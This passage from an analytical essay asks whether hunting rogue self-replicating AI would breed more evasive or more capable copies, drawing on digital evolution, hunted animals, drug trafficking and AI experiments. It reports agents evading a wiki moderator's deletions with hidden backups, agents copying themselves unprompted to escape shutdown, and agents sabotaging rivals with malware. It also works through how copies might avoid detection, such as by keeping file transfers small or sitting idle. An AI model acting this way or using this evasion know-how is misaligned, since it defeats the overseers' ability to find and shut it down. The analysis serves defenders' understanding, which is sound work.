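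That warning is the most general form of the case against suppression, and it is too strong. The earlier model showed that hunting selects for evasion only if evasion is heritable and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Even then, heavy enough hunting can drive the population towards extinction.

Boudry answered in a PNAS commentary in July and gives a longer version in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* He accepts the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but thinks the PNAS article exaggerates how close AI is to an ecosystem. One of the article's main examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Boudry points out that humans chose the coding tests that determine which versions reproduce. The article also argues that nobody is in charge once thousands of people can modify open-weight models. He replies that medieval farmers were still breeding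 their crops, even though there were thousands of them and they had no central plan.

He is less convincing on intelligence. He notes that chess programs have become far better than any human without becoming harder to control, but skill at chess, unlike skill at breaking into servers, gives a program no means of escape.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that serious and irreversible risks justify action before the evidence is complete. They say developers can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. As evidence of urgency, they cite two experiments. In one, AI systems replicated without an explicit instruction to do so. They describe the other, by Palisade, as unauthorised self-copying, but Palisade's prompt told the agents to copy themselves. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these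 abilities, but argue that the abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that excessive precaution does harm too, citing opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified rice. He adds that dog breeders also judged animals by their outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing, and neither side has a measurement that could settle it.

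Rana and Singh propose to make the question measurable by checking an AI system for five properties: replication, heritable persistence, a source of variation, selection pressure, and access to an environment such as cloud servers. A rogue AI that copies itself across the internet while people hunt it already has replication, selection pressure and access. It is still unclear how much its copies vary and how much of that variation lasts.

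The two sides largely agree about AI that has already escaped human control. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems that went feral, reproducing on their own and competing for resources, could pose a grave danger. Boudry thinks this will plausibly happen one day, through accident or malice, and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He also agrees with Müller and colleagues that trying to wipe out feral AI would favour strains that are harder to remove, though he doesn't think this would mean the end of the world.

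A rogue AI lineage is feral only once nobody is deciding which version to release next. A criminal who launches a worm, rewrites it and chooses the next version to release is acting as a breeder, as Emotet's operators did.

A rogue AI would also start out with traits its developers had given it, much as feral animals and plants start out with traits from domestication. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of such animals and plants, notes that domestication can leave them poorly suited to life in the wild, yet some succeed anyway. For AI, the inherited traits would include habits from training, such as refusing certain requests. If copies passed on their weights exactly, removing some copies could not gradually weaken those habits in the rest. It could only favour instructions that got around the habits, or lineages that had switched to a model without them.

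### Programs that played dead

Computer scientists have studied evolving programs in closed digital worlds for more than three decades. In one case, removing programs led the population to evolve a way to evade a test. This happened in Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processor time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, describes the case.

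Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study how programs cope with harmful mutations. Programs in Avida can earn extra processor time by performing small tasks, which lets them copy themselves faster. To keep such improvements out of the experiment, Ofria had the system pause after each mutation, measure the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and delete any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

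Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them, so they appeared dead during the test and copied quickly everywhere else.

Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying speeds still rose. The programs used the random inputs to perform the rewarding tasks only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing as slow. The system tested only new mutants, so once a mutant passed, its exact copies were never tested. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each lineage in the main environment and deleting any program that would copy itself faster than its ancestors.

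The programs in Avida could not reason or know that the test existed. Removal and random errors were still enough to produce evasion, and a different form of evasion when the test improved. This strongly supports the basic mechanism, because Ofria inspected every mutant, which nobody hunting rogue AI could do.

But Avida gave its programs a steady supply of mutations and a place to run. A rogue AI that copied its files exactly would have no mutations, and on the open internet it would have to break into or rent every machine it used. The story also doesn't include the figures needed to estimate how quickly a rogue population might do the same.

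### A market that removed agents

Pilgrim and colleagues ran a similar experiment with modern AI agents. Each population had 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, with two multiplications of five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, which received a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

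One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. Another had no fine for mistakes but charged agents one unit for every token they wrote. In a third setting, which had no money, the researchers removed two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

| | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
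| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random removal | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Agents in the token market became much less accurate, even though accuracy had no effect on their income. Across all three settings, agents that wrote more also tended to get more answers right, because Claude does better at arithmetic when it writes out the steps. Selection for short answers therefore removed the written steps and most of the correct answers. Instructions late in the token market included "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market included double-checking calculations.

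Answers in the accuracy market also grew longer, although the market did not reward length. Selection may not have caused this, because answers grew longer under random removal too, and the final difference between the two settings was not statistically significant. Accuracy also rose under random removal. That rise was not significant either, but it suggests that Claude may tend to make instructions more careful whenever it rewords them. A rogue population could shift in the same way, even if nobody hunted it, if a model kept rewording its instructions.

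The agents never learned the rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not have planned any of this. But the pressure was severe. An average agent in the token market used 309 tokens an answer, lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. At 160 tokens an answer it still lost 60 units a round, which would bankrupt it in the seventeenth.

In eight of the ten token-market runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. Anything else in that founder's instructions could have spread along with the habit of answering briefly. If hunters mostly found copies that did a lot of computing, the survivors might likewise share one lineage's unrelated quirks, some of which could make them easier to recognise.

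Pilgrim and colleagues wanted to show that such evolution can happen, and their experiment made it easy. They told Claude to vary the instructions every time it made a new agent, filled every vacancy immediately and used a single model. No agent had to find a machine, copy itself or hide from anyone. On the open internet, most copies might pass on their instructions word for word, and many removed copies would leave no replacement. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how often a clumsy copy would give rise to an evasive one, which is the number that matters most for evolutionary rescue.

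## When the hunted can reason and share what they learn

The agents in that market never found out why others went bankrupt. A rogue copy running a capable model might notice that other copies were disappearing, guess why, change its behaviour and warn those that remained. Such directed change, which agents make because they have worked out or learned that it will help, would make the population harder to find. Hunted whales, elk and drug traffickers seem to have changed this way, and in 2026 some AI agents did too.

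### Separating selection from learning

Biologists use the Price equation to split a change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to individuals changing. Suppose 100 copies are running, of which 10 are evasive and 90 are clumsy. One sweep removes half the clumsy copies and a tenth of the evasive ones. Half of the surviving clumsy copies then work out what happened and adopt the evasive copies' trick.

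| | Clumsy copies | Evasive copies | Evasive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sweep | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| After the sweep | 45 | 9 | 16.7% |
| After learning (on average) | 22.5 | 31.5 | 58.3% |

Selection raises the evasive share by 6.7 percentage points, and learning raises it by another 41.7. The equation is:

> w̄ × Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is 1 for an evasive copy and 0 for a clumsy one, so its average, z̄, is the share of copies that are evasive. The number of successors a copy leaves is w, which is 1 if the copy survives the sweep and 0 if it doesn't. The average of w, written w̄, is 0.54.

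The covariance, cov(w, z), measures how closely survival goes with evasiveness. It equals 0.09 (the share of the original copies that were evasive and survived) minus 0.54 × 0.10, or 0.036. The last term is the sum of the changes within surviving copies divided by the original 100, or 0.225. Dividing 0.036 and 0.225 by 0.54 gives the 6.7 and 41.7 points.

Selection alone could also raise the evasive share to 58%, but only after many more removals. If hunters repeated the sweep and no copy learned or replicated, the share would first pass 58% on the fifth sweep, when about nine copies would be left. With learning, it reaches 58% after one sweep, with 54 copies still running.

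Selection can also lower the share of evasive copies while learning raises it. Suppose the hunters' method removes half of the evasive copies but only a tenth of the clumsy ones. The evasive share falls from 10% to 5.8%. If half of the surviving clumsy copies then learn to hide, it rises to 53%. Anyone who saw only the rise from 10% to 53% would wrongly conclude that the removals had favoured evasive copies.

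*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) demonstrates the same problem with simulated songs. In each simulation, 1,000 singers per generation learned from the generation before, and songs became simpler over 20 generations. In one version, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but forgot some of the complicated passages. In a third, they preferred virtuosos with complicated songs, but forgot enough to outweigh that preference. The three graphs of song complexity look almost identical, so we cannot tell from a steady trend whether selection caused it.

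The equation describes a past change but doesn't predict the next one. It also needs clear lines of descent. If two copies keep correcting each other's notes, each is partly the other's ancestor, and Nettle argues that fitness then has no simple measure.

Learning can also change a uniform population. If none of the 100 copies were evasive, the sweep would have nothing to select and survivors would have no trick to imitate, but they could still invent one. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about* calls this "guided variation", where individuals change a trait themselves, and notes that it works however little variation a population contains. So hunting could give identical copies a reason to change, even though it can't select among them.

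### Whales that learned from other whales

In the nineteenth century, American whalers hunted sperm whales in the North Pacific from rowing boats with hand-thrown harpoons. Whitehead, Smith and Rendell (2021), in *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers*, analysed logbooks covering 77,749 days of searching, including 2,405 days when crews sighted sperm whales. In the first 2.4 years after whalers began sighting sperm whales within 1,000 kilometres of a location, the number of whales they harpooned per day with a sighting fell by about 58%, then levelled off.

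In other oceans, the first crews to reach these North Pacific regions caught about as many whales per sighting as crews that entered the regions five to nine years after the first sighting, so the first crews were not simply better at whaling.

The whalers met the whales too rarely for selection, in which they would have killed the easiest targets first and left the wary ones. At the rate Whitehead and colleagues estimated, an average group met whalers about once in nine years, so only about a quarter of groups would have met them within 2.4 years. Even if every vulnerable whale had died at its first encounter, about three quarters of the vulnerable whales would still have been alive. The best-fitting selection model also required that 2.2% of the whales be harpooned every time they were sighted and the rest only 1.6% of the time, a contrast the researchers thought unrealistic.

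Learning only from their own experience would have been too slow for the same reason. But sperm whales travel in groups of about two family units, which stay together for a week or two before regrouping. If one experienced unit was enough to make the whole group evade the boats, the share of groups that benefited after 2.4 years would have been about 43% instead of 24%. A model with this kind of social learning explained 40% of the variation in the whalers' success, compared with 28% for models of selection or of learning within units.

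The evidence is indirect because it comes from harpooning records, not from observations of whales teaching or copying one another. Whitehead and colleagues allow that the other explanations together might produce a steep decline. But the whalers wrote that whales had begun to warn each other, flee upwind and attack boats.

Sperm whales defend themselves against killer whales by gathering at the surface and fighting back. This made them easy to harpoon, so their most useful response to whalers may have been to stop doing it. A rogue copy might likewise gain more from giving up a conspicuous habit than from learning a new skill.

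Each attack also left many witnesses. The researchers estimate that early crews harpooned about one whale per encounter from a group of about 22. Rogue copies on unrelated servers would usually not notice each other's removal unless they had set up a way to keep in touch.

### Elk that grew more cautious

*Human selection of elk behavioural traits in a landscape of fear* (2012) found both selection and learning in one elk population in western Canada, using satellite tracking of 45 two-year-old males and 77 females. Hunters tended to shoot elk that moved around more and spent more time in the open. The males they shot had already been moving more than the surviving males before the season opened, so the hunters were removing bolder animals. Females that survived moved less as they got older, unlike those that hunters eventually shot, and every female over nine years old survived.

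Old elk could be cautious only because hunters had shot the bold ones years earlier. Thurfjell, Ciuti and Boyce (2017) tested this in *Learning from the mistakes of others* by following 49 females for two to five years each. If selection were the whole explanation, older elk would differ from younger ones, but no individual would become more cautious with time. Statistical models that let each elk change in its own way as it aged fitted the data far better than models that did not.

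The older females also adjusted to the kind of hunter, moving to steep ground more during the bow season than during the rifle season. They used forest more when they were near roads. Ageing might slow an elk down without teaching it anything, but it would not by itself explain these adjustments.

The males had less chance to learn. Hunters shot roughly half of the males in the long-term project, compared with about a fifth of the females, and Thurfjell and colleagues argue that bold males rarely lived long enough to benefit from experience. Heavy hunting can therefore strengthen selection while weakening learning. It would do less to weaken learning in rogue AI if copies passed on their notes before hunters found them, because the lineage could learn even if each copy ran only briefly.

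An animal can learn from a removal without living in a herd. In *Naivety dies with the calf*, Graf, Thurfjell and colleagues (2024) studied moose, which mostly live alone, and found that mothers that had lost a calf to hunters used different habitat the following season. A rogue copy that lost contact with a copy it had launched would be in a similar position.

### Traffickers who move after a seizure

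People who study drug trafficking disagree about whether police pressure weeds out the less skilled traffickers or teaches traffickers to evade capture. The Common Dreams opinion piece *What Darwin Teaches About the Drug War* (2007) argues that police catch the careless and leave the most cunning to prosper, and compares this to the overuse of antibiotics.

In *When Criminals Out-Smart the State*, the political scientist Michael Kenney (1999) asks why the Colombian government could not defeat trafficking organisations that were presumably weaker than it was. In his later book, *From Pablo to Osama*, Kenney draws on interviews with former traffickers and attributes the organisations' resilience partly to how they learn, changing what they do in response to experience and storing the knowledge in procedures. A procedure remains after police arrest the person who devised it, much as a rogue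 lineage's notes would remain after hunters removed the copy that wrote them.

Between 1996 and 2017, the area that traffickers used to move cocaine towards the United States grew from 2 million to 7 million square miles. Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues built a computer model, NarcoLogic, to find out whether efforts to intercept the cocaine had caused this spread (*Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*, 2019).

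The model covers Central America and runs month by month. Two trafficking organisations decide which local transport groups to use, and one law-enforcement agency decides which routes to watch. When the agency seizes a shipment, the groups at both ends of that route raise their estimate of the risk. The organisations can then expand into new places or concentrate on fewer.

At first, the simulated traffickers used long, direct routes, which were the most profitable but also the riskiest. As seizures mounted, they gave up some profit by switching to shorter routes further south. After moving into a new area, they sent large shipments through one or two places, then split them up once seizures began there. Magliocca and colleagues compared the results with US records of cocaine shipments and found that the model reproduced the real southward shift.

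The model reproduced the observed drug shipments only when traffickers could coordinate across the whole network. When each transport group considered only its own local costs and risks, the simulated shipments were too small, too late or missing in every district the researchers examined except one, where they were far too large. If rogue copies are like the traffickers, pooling information about losses could matter more than how well any one copy reasons.

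However, interdiction in NarcoLogic seizes cocaine but never removes traffickers, so the model shows that learning could have produced the spread without comparing learning to selection as an explanation. It also suggests that the hunters' own learning may not be enough. The simulated agency shifted its forces towards the routes where it expected most success, and its capacity grew as it seized more, yet the traffickers kept finding new routes.

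Traffickers also seem to have adapted when the removals were deadlier. According to a Washington Post report quoted by the Cato Institute (2026), Drug Enforcement Administration analysts found that US strikes on alleged trafficking boats had not affected the supply or price of cocaine in the United States but had led traffickers to change their tactics. Even if the crew of a destroyed boat can't report what happened, whoever sent it knows that it didn't arrive.

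### AI agents under removal

In June 2026, a volunteer moderator unknowingly ran a small experiment on AI agents by deleting pages from an old German-language wiki. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were doing timed research tasks and used the wiki to leave each other answers and tips, although their developers had intended them only to read the web.

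Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the moderator first cleaned up the agents' posts on 2 June. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup pages with names starting with ZZZ. One agent posted a notice that a deletion sweep was under way and named the backup page to try if the current one vanished.

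Selection could have produced the same result more slowly. If the agents had named pages at random and reused the names of pages that lasted, names from the end of the alphabet would have become more common. Instead, although only pages had been removed and no agents, one agent worked out the pattern and told the others the same day.

OpenAI probably ended the episode, as collusion.wiki concludes. Internet addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents stopped abruptly the next day, apart from a brief return on 1 and 2 July. OpenAI could switch off the agents wherever their pages appeared in the alphabet, so the backups did not protect them. Because OpenAI could do this, the agents were not rogue AI as defined here. Hunters looking for copies on strangers' machines would be closer to the moderator's position than to OpenAI's.

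Agents may have kept using the trick after the wiki incident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, writes that the episode explains where the "zz" prefix in a later incident came from. How the prefix carried over is unclear. Willison suggests a possible explanation for the agents' choice of wiki that could also apply to the prefix. If OpenAI was training the model during these tasks, the training could have put the knowledge into its weights, so new agents would have started with it. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Willison wrote.

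Other agents have faced removal in controlled tests, with much less impressive results. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) told agents to keep an online service available while an automated process kept shutting down instances of it. The researchers prompted the agents to respond if the number of instances fell, but did not tell them how. Starting more instances in the same installation did not help, because the process would shut those down too. An agent succeeded if it realised this and set up a separate installation.

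Of the 21 model variants tested, 18 noticed the threat in every run, but 14 never completed the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, at 70%. Mistral Small 3.1 started new instances in every run but never set up a separate installation. In one run, an agent using Qwen2.5-72B twice saw the number of instances drop and reset it to nine each time.

Asking a model to reason for longer did not help. With extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 40% of runs, compared with 70% without it. The success rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs per model, so the difference could easily be chance. All of the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But the failures show that an agent can recognise a threat and still not learn from it.

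SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which agents tried to remove one another. The researchers assigned three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. All three ran on the same Claude model, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Over four hours, every model tested concluded that the other agents were deliberately blocking its work. Agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs, and in some cases released self-replicating malware.

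Some agents gave up. Others realised that their instructions conflicted, stopped fighting, wrote down what they had done and sometimes asked for a human. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 more often won by force or never settled the conflict. But the most advanced models often locked their rivals out before negotiating. Being attacked made many of these agents more aggressive rather than quieter, at least at first, which would probably get them noticed on a stranger's network.

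### Why learning can outpace selection

Learning can change a population before removal has much effect on it. The whales changed when whalers had harpooned only around 1% of them, by the researchers' estimates, and the wiki agents changed without any being removed.

A useful trick can also spread between unrelated lineages, which can raise the chance of evolutionary rescue. In the earlier fast-kill example, a population whose copies turned evasive at a rate of 0.001 per week had a 63% chance of rescue, because it produced only two evasive copies on average and half of the lineages they started died out. If the first copy to work out a trick could immediately tell all the others, the chance would rise to as much as 86%, because the trick would survive even if that copy's lineage died out.

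Copies that share a base model might not even need to tell each other what they learn. SecurityWeek reports that in other Anthropic tests, agents built on identical models tended to make the same decisions when given the same prompt. A thousand identical copies that noticed the same signs of a hunt might all change their behavior in the same way within hours.

An agent can also act on a warning about a threat it has never met, whereas selection cannot prepare a population for such a threat. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which an agent working on an unrelated task came across signs that people intended to shut it down. In some runs, it copied itself first, without being told to. A rogue copy could also read what security companies publish about their methods, just as the people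 who wrote Conficker and Emotet could follow what defenders were doing.

The PNAS dispute over whether AI is becoming evolvable is mostly about who controls selection, and it leaves out copies that can reason and share what they learn. A population of such copies could become harder to find even if they never varied at random and hunters removed them without regard to behaviour.

### What the survivors don't know

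Surviving copies would find it hard to learn from a removal because the copy that knew most about it is gone. Hunters might have found it, but it might also have crashed, or the server's owner might have reinstalled the operating system. According to collusion.wiki, the OpenAI agents set up heartbeats, regular signals that would show when their runs had ended. If a copy's heartbeat stopped, the others could tell when it had disappeared but would still not know the cause.

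To learn which behaviour is safer, a copy also needs to know of others that behaved differently. With a full list of the 100 copies in the first example, it could easily see that evasion was safer, since half of the clumsy copies vanished and only a tenth of the evasive ones did. But if a copy knows of just four others, there is about a 66% chance that all four are clumsy. In that case, it would probably see at least one vanish and learn that copies were disappearing, but not that any other behaviour was safer.

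Agents misread what happens to them even when they have good information. The Claude agents in Anthropic's test mistook contradictory instructions for sabotage. In the termination test, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a separate installation that worked. It then checked the old one, saw it was still shrinking, and built another installation it did not need.

Such mistakes could help hunters. Suppose hunters find copies through payment records, but the survivors wrongly conclude that large file transfers gave the others away and start moving files in tiny pieces. At the rates used earlier, this would cut their growth from 0.50 to 0.30 per week and leave their removal rate at 0.60. Their numbers would then halve every 2.3 weeks instead of every seven.

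A lesson learned in one place may also be wrong in another. In *The role of human hunters and natural predators*, Gulotta, Wightman and colleagues (2024) tracked 109 male wild turkeys in Georgia and South Carolina. Hunters in one state tended to shoot the birds that took risks, while those in the other mostly shot cautious ones. A turkey that had learned caution from the first group of hunters would have been worse off with the second. Security teams at different companies also work differently, so a rule shared widely among AI copies would be wrong for some of those teams.

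Copies could overcome many of these problems by pooling what they know, but hunters could find the channel they share. The wiki saved nearly everything the agents wrote, including most of the pages the moderator deleted, and outside researchers later reconstructed the conversation. The notice about the alphabetical deletions was public, so the moderator could have read it too and started from the other end of the alphabet. A trick that many copies adopt can also help hunters identify them. The ZZZ prefix, for example, made the backups easy to search for.

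Hunters who found such a channel could also plant false explanations in it. Anthropic's tests suggest this would work some of the time. Agents tended to set aside information that only they had and go along with what the group seemed to believe, even when that information should have changed the outcome, so a copy that recognised a false explanation might not correct the others. But newer models were better at detecting lies from their sources, even without warning.

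Closing a channel would help less once a lesson had spread. In another of the tests, agents in a simulated market began coordinating their prices within a few rounds of contact and kept matching prices after the researchers cut off communication.

The hunters learn more from each capture than the survivors do. They get the captured copy's instructions and notes, which show what information it had about them. Often they also get its weights, so they can run it in a laboratory to see what it would do next. If copies share notes, one capture could expose tricks used by lineages the hunters have never seen.

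Hunters lose this advantage if they destroy copies without examining them. According to the Washington Post report, the strikes on boats were undermining traditional investigative methods, presumably in part because nobody can question a dead crew or search a sunken boat. An administrator who wipes an infected server as soon as an alarm goes off likewise destroys evidence along with the infection.

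The organisations hunting rogue AI are also often slow to act on what they learn. A copy can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, while security companies have to test a new detection rule against harmless software and persuade customers to install it. Surviving copies have worse information than the hunters but can use it sooner, and no experiment has yet shown whether speed or better information matters more.

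### Lying low and giving up

An agent that knows people are hunting it could also stop copying itself, delay its work or shut down the activities easiest to detect until the search seemed to be over. This would resemble the dormancy of bacteria under ampicillin, except that the agent could use what it observed to decide when to stop and restart. An agent that noticed a search every Monday could adjust within a few weeks, but if the hunters then changed the day, it would have to learn the new schedule.

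A hunted copy might also give up for good. Some of the Claude agents did so when others kept undoing their work. Some asked for human help, which for a rogue copy would amount to turning itself in. But those agents had ordinary programming tasks and no particular reason to persist. A copy might behave differently if a criminal had told it to survive no matter what, or if its goals required it to keep running.

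Selection can also act on the willingness to give up. Suppose 980 of 1,000 copies stopped permanently and 20 carried on because their instructions were different. Every later copy would descend from those 20 and inherit instructions to persist. If the 20 had carried on only by chance, their descendants would be as likely to give up as the original 1,000 were.

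## Whether the survivors would be more capable or only quieter

Persistence takes no particular skill, and neither do many ways of hiding. Removing rogue copies could therefore leave a population that is persistent and hard to find but no better than its ancestors at breaking into systems, earning money or planning. The survivors would be more capable only if the copies that hide best also tend to be the most skilled.

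### When hiding takes skill

In correlated selection, removing individuals based on one trait also changes how common another is, because the two tend to occur together. Suppose 200 of 1,000 copies are skilled, and hunters remove every copy that isn't well hidden.

| | Skilled copies | Unskilled copies | Skilled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hunt | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Half of each kind hide well | 100 | 400 | 20% |
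| Half of the skilled and a tenth of the unskilled hide well | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| A fifth of the skilled and half of the unskilled hide well | 40 | 400 | 9% |

The last row could describe a population in which skilled copies take on more work and so attract more attention. If removal depends only on how well copies hide, and skill rises or falls steadily with hiding, then:

> change in average skill = correlation between skill and hiding × change in average hiding

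If the correlation between hiding and skill were 0.3, a hunt that raised average hiding by one standard deviation (a measure of how much copies typically differ) would raise average skill by 0.3 standard deviations. Average skill would fall by the same amount if the correlation were −0.3.

Even when the skilled share rises to 56%, there are only half as many skilled copies as before. Removing copies does not make the survivors more skilled, so none of them can be more capable than the best existing copy unless better variants also arise.

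A copy can hide easily by using a small model, sitting idle or staying on machines that nobody checks. Other ways of hiding require it to work out how the defenders search. In the termination test by Liu and colleagues, most models never found a way around the shutdowns, so a hunt that worked like that test would favour capable models. But where sitting idle protects a copy just as well, removing the copies that are found also favours idle ones, and a single line of instructions is enough to make a copy sit idle.

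Hintze bred two lineages of tiny language models that show how much the survivors' capabilities depend on what survival requires. In one, selection rewarded accurate copying that used little computation. The computation needed for each copy fell more than 20,000-fold, and the models lost their attention layer, which lets a language model relate one piece of text to another. They could still copy themselves by storing which character belonged in which position.

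The other lineage had to play the block-catching game. The player has a blind spot, so it must remember what it has seen to tell small blocks from large ones. Without memory, no player can get more than 77.5% right. The lineage passed that score within eight steps and eventually produced a perfect player, which scored only 50% when Hintze disabled its memory. Selection thus built up the use of memory in the lineage whose task required it, and discarded attention in the lineage that could copy without it.

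If a rogue copy passed on its weights exactly, its descendants would keep its attention layer. They could still lose skills stored in its instructions or notes, just as agents in the token market lost the written steps that made their arithmetic accurate.

The best reason to expect hunting to favour more capable models is that they need fewer attempts to copy themselves, and each failed attempt could raise an alarm. In Palisade's tests, Claude Opus 4 needed an average of 18 attempts to produce one working copy, while Opus 4.6 needed about 1.2. Palisade's targets had no alarms, however, so the tests cannot show how much this difference would help a model avoid detection.

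### What a quiet copy gives up

Air and colleagues list the signals that a self-replicating agent produces: large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new programs for running a model, and network scanning. A copy can reduce most of these signals by doing less, but they come from the activities that let it grow.

File transfers show the problem most clearly. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's experiments takes up about 119 gigabytes, and experts told Live Science that moving models of that size around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. A copy could send the file in small pieces, but hunters might then find the copy before it finished. Suppose hunters remove copies at a rate of 0.15 per week, the rate for evasive copies in the earlier model, and each copy sends one set of weights at a time.

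| Data sent per day | Time to make one new copy | Average number of new copies before removal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 12 days | 3.4 |
| 3.7 GB | 32 days | 1.0 |
| 1 GB | 119 days | 0.08 |

Copies that transfer less than about 3.7 gigabytes a day no longer replace themselves. Slower transfers should also make a copy harder to find, but at one gigabyte a day, the removal rate would have to fall below about 0.04 per week for copies to replace themselves. The average copy would then have to last almost six months.

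The largest models could hardly spread this way. Nolan reports that some may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, 5 trillion parameters would take up 10,000 gigabytes, and sending them at 3.7 gigabytes a day would take more than seven years.

The cost of hardware also limits how long a copy can stay idle. Air and colleagues put the cost of renting hardware for a 27-billion-parameter model at $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $170 to $340 a week, and the rent is the same whether or not the copy is working. A copy on rented hardware therefore has to live off savings or keep earning, which leaves payment records. Copies can afford long idle periods mainly on stolen machines.

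Neglected household devices would give a rogue AI little computing power for reasoning. At the speed they reached in Anthropic's test, the 15 television boxes together would generate about 34,000 tokens a day, and an answer as long as those at the start of the market experiment would take 13 minutes.

Smaller models are easier to hide but much less useful. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes installing a model with 1 billion parameters on a cheap computer that controls lights at home. The model's file is 768 megabytes, so by the same arithmetic a copy could replace itself by sending about 24 megabytes a day. Saxton gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist.

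Hintze also tested which models could write a program that trains a self-copying language model. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two open-weight models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. None of the 18 compressed models that Hintze ran locally succeeded, although the largest had 30 billion parameters. Writing such a program is a different skill from evasion, but the results suggest that a copy small enough to hide almost anywhere would struggle with hiding methods that require technical work.

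The worm built by Guan and colleagues partly avoids this limit. Copies on weak devices send their prompts to captured machines with GPUs, so the worm can occupy devices that couldn't run its model. But every prompt and response crosses the network, where defenders could notice the traffic and trace it to the GPU.

### When the trade-off loosens

Old computers can already outperform the television boxes. In *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, Findley (2026) ran a 26-billion-parameter version of the same model family on a server that had no GPU and cost less than $300. The model wrote about 5.2 tokens per second, 13 times as fast as the boxes, which together cost about $825. It read new text at about 16 tokens per second, so a copy would need around ten minutes to read 10,000 tokens of inherited notes.

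Staying hidden would cancel most of that gain. If a copy limited itself to 5% of the server's processing time to avoid slowing the owner's work, it would write about 22,000 tokens a day, fewer than the boxes write at full speed.

Copies can also avoid sending weights to each other. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent realised the model was available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and downloaded it from there unprompted. Air and colleagues point out that large model downloads and GPU servers are routine in organisations that work on AI. A copy there could run a large model without its file transfers standing out, though owners of expensive GPUs have good reason to check who is using them.

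The biggest change would come from better small models. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one data-centre GPU, already matches the 33% success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Palisade's test. Guan and colleagues found that a scaffold can make up for much of the knowledge a small model lacks, for example by supplying the exact form of a command. Such text makes a copy more skilled and adds almost nothing to its size. As small models improve, a copy will give up less capability by staying small, so the quietest copies could also be quite capable.

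### Deadlier viruses in vaccinated chickens

The strongest biological evidence that an incomplete defence can favour more dangerous variants comes from Marek's disease, a viral illness that causes tumours and paralysis in chickens. The vaccines against it are "leaky", meaning they protect birds from illness but still let them catch and spread the virus.

In *Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens*, Read, Baigent and colleagues (2015) infected chickens with strains of the virus that differed in deadliness. Some birds had been vaccinated, and others had immunity from their vaccinated mothers. Both kinds kept infected birds alive longer. This helped the deadlier strains most, because they would otherwise have killed their hosts before spreading far.

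*The Need for Evolutionarily Rational Disease Interventions*, a commentary on the experiment, explains the theory behind it. A fast-growing strain spreads more per day but loses its host sooner, and a leaky vaccine removes much of that penalty. With invented numbers, each infected bird might infect this many others:

| | Mild strain | Deadly strain |
|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated birds | 0.2 a day for 30 days = 6 | 0.5 a day for 5 days = 2.5 |
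| Vaccinated birds | 0.1 a day for 30 days = 3 | 0.25 a day for 30 days = 7.5 |

The vaccine in this example halves the daily spread of both strains. The deadly strain's total spread still triples, because its hosts survive six times as long.

In poultry farming, the virus became deadlier in steps, which repeatedly came soon after the release of a new vaccine. However, *Livestock disease resilience*, a review that describes this history, finds no direct evidence from transmission studies that the vaccines drove the change. The chicken experiment shows that vaccination gives deadly strains an advantage, but it did not observe those strains evolving.

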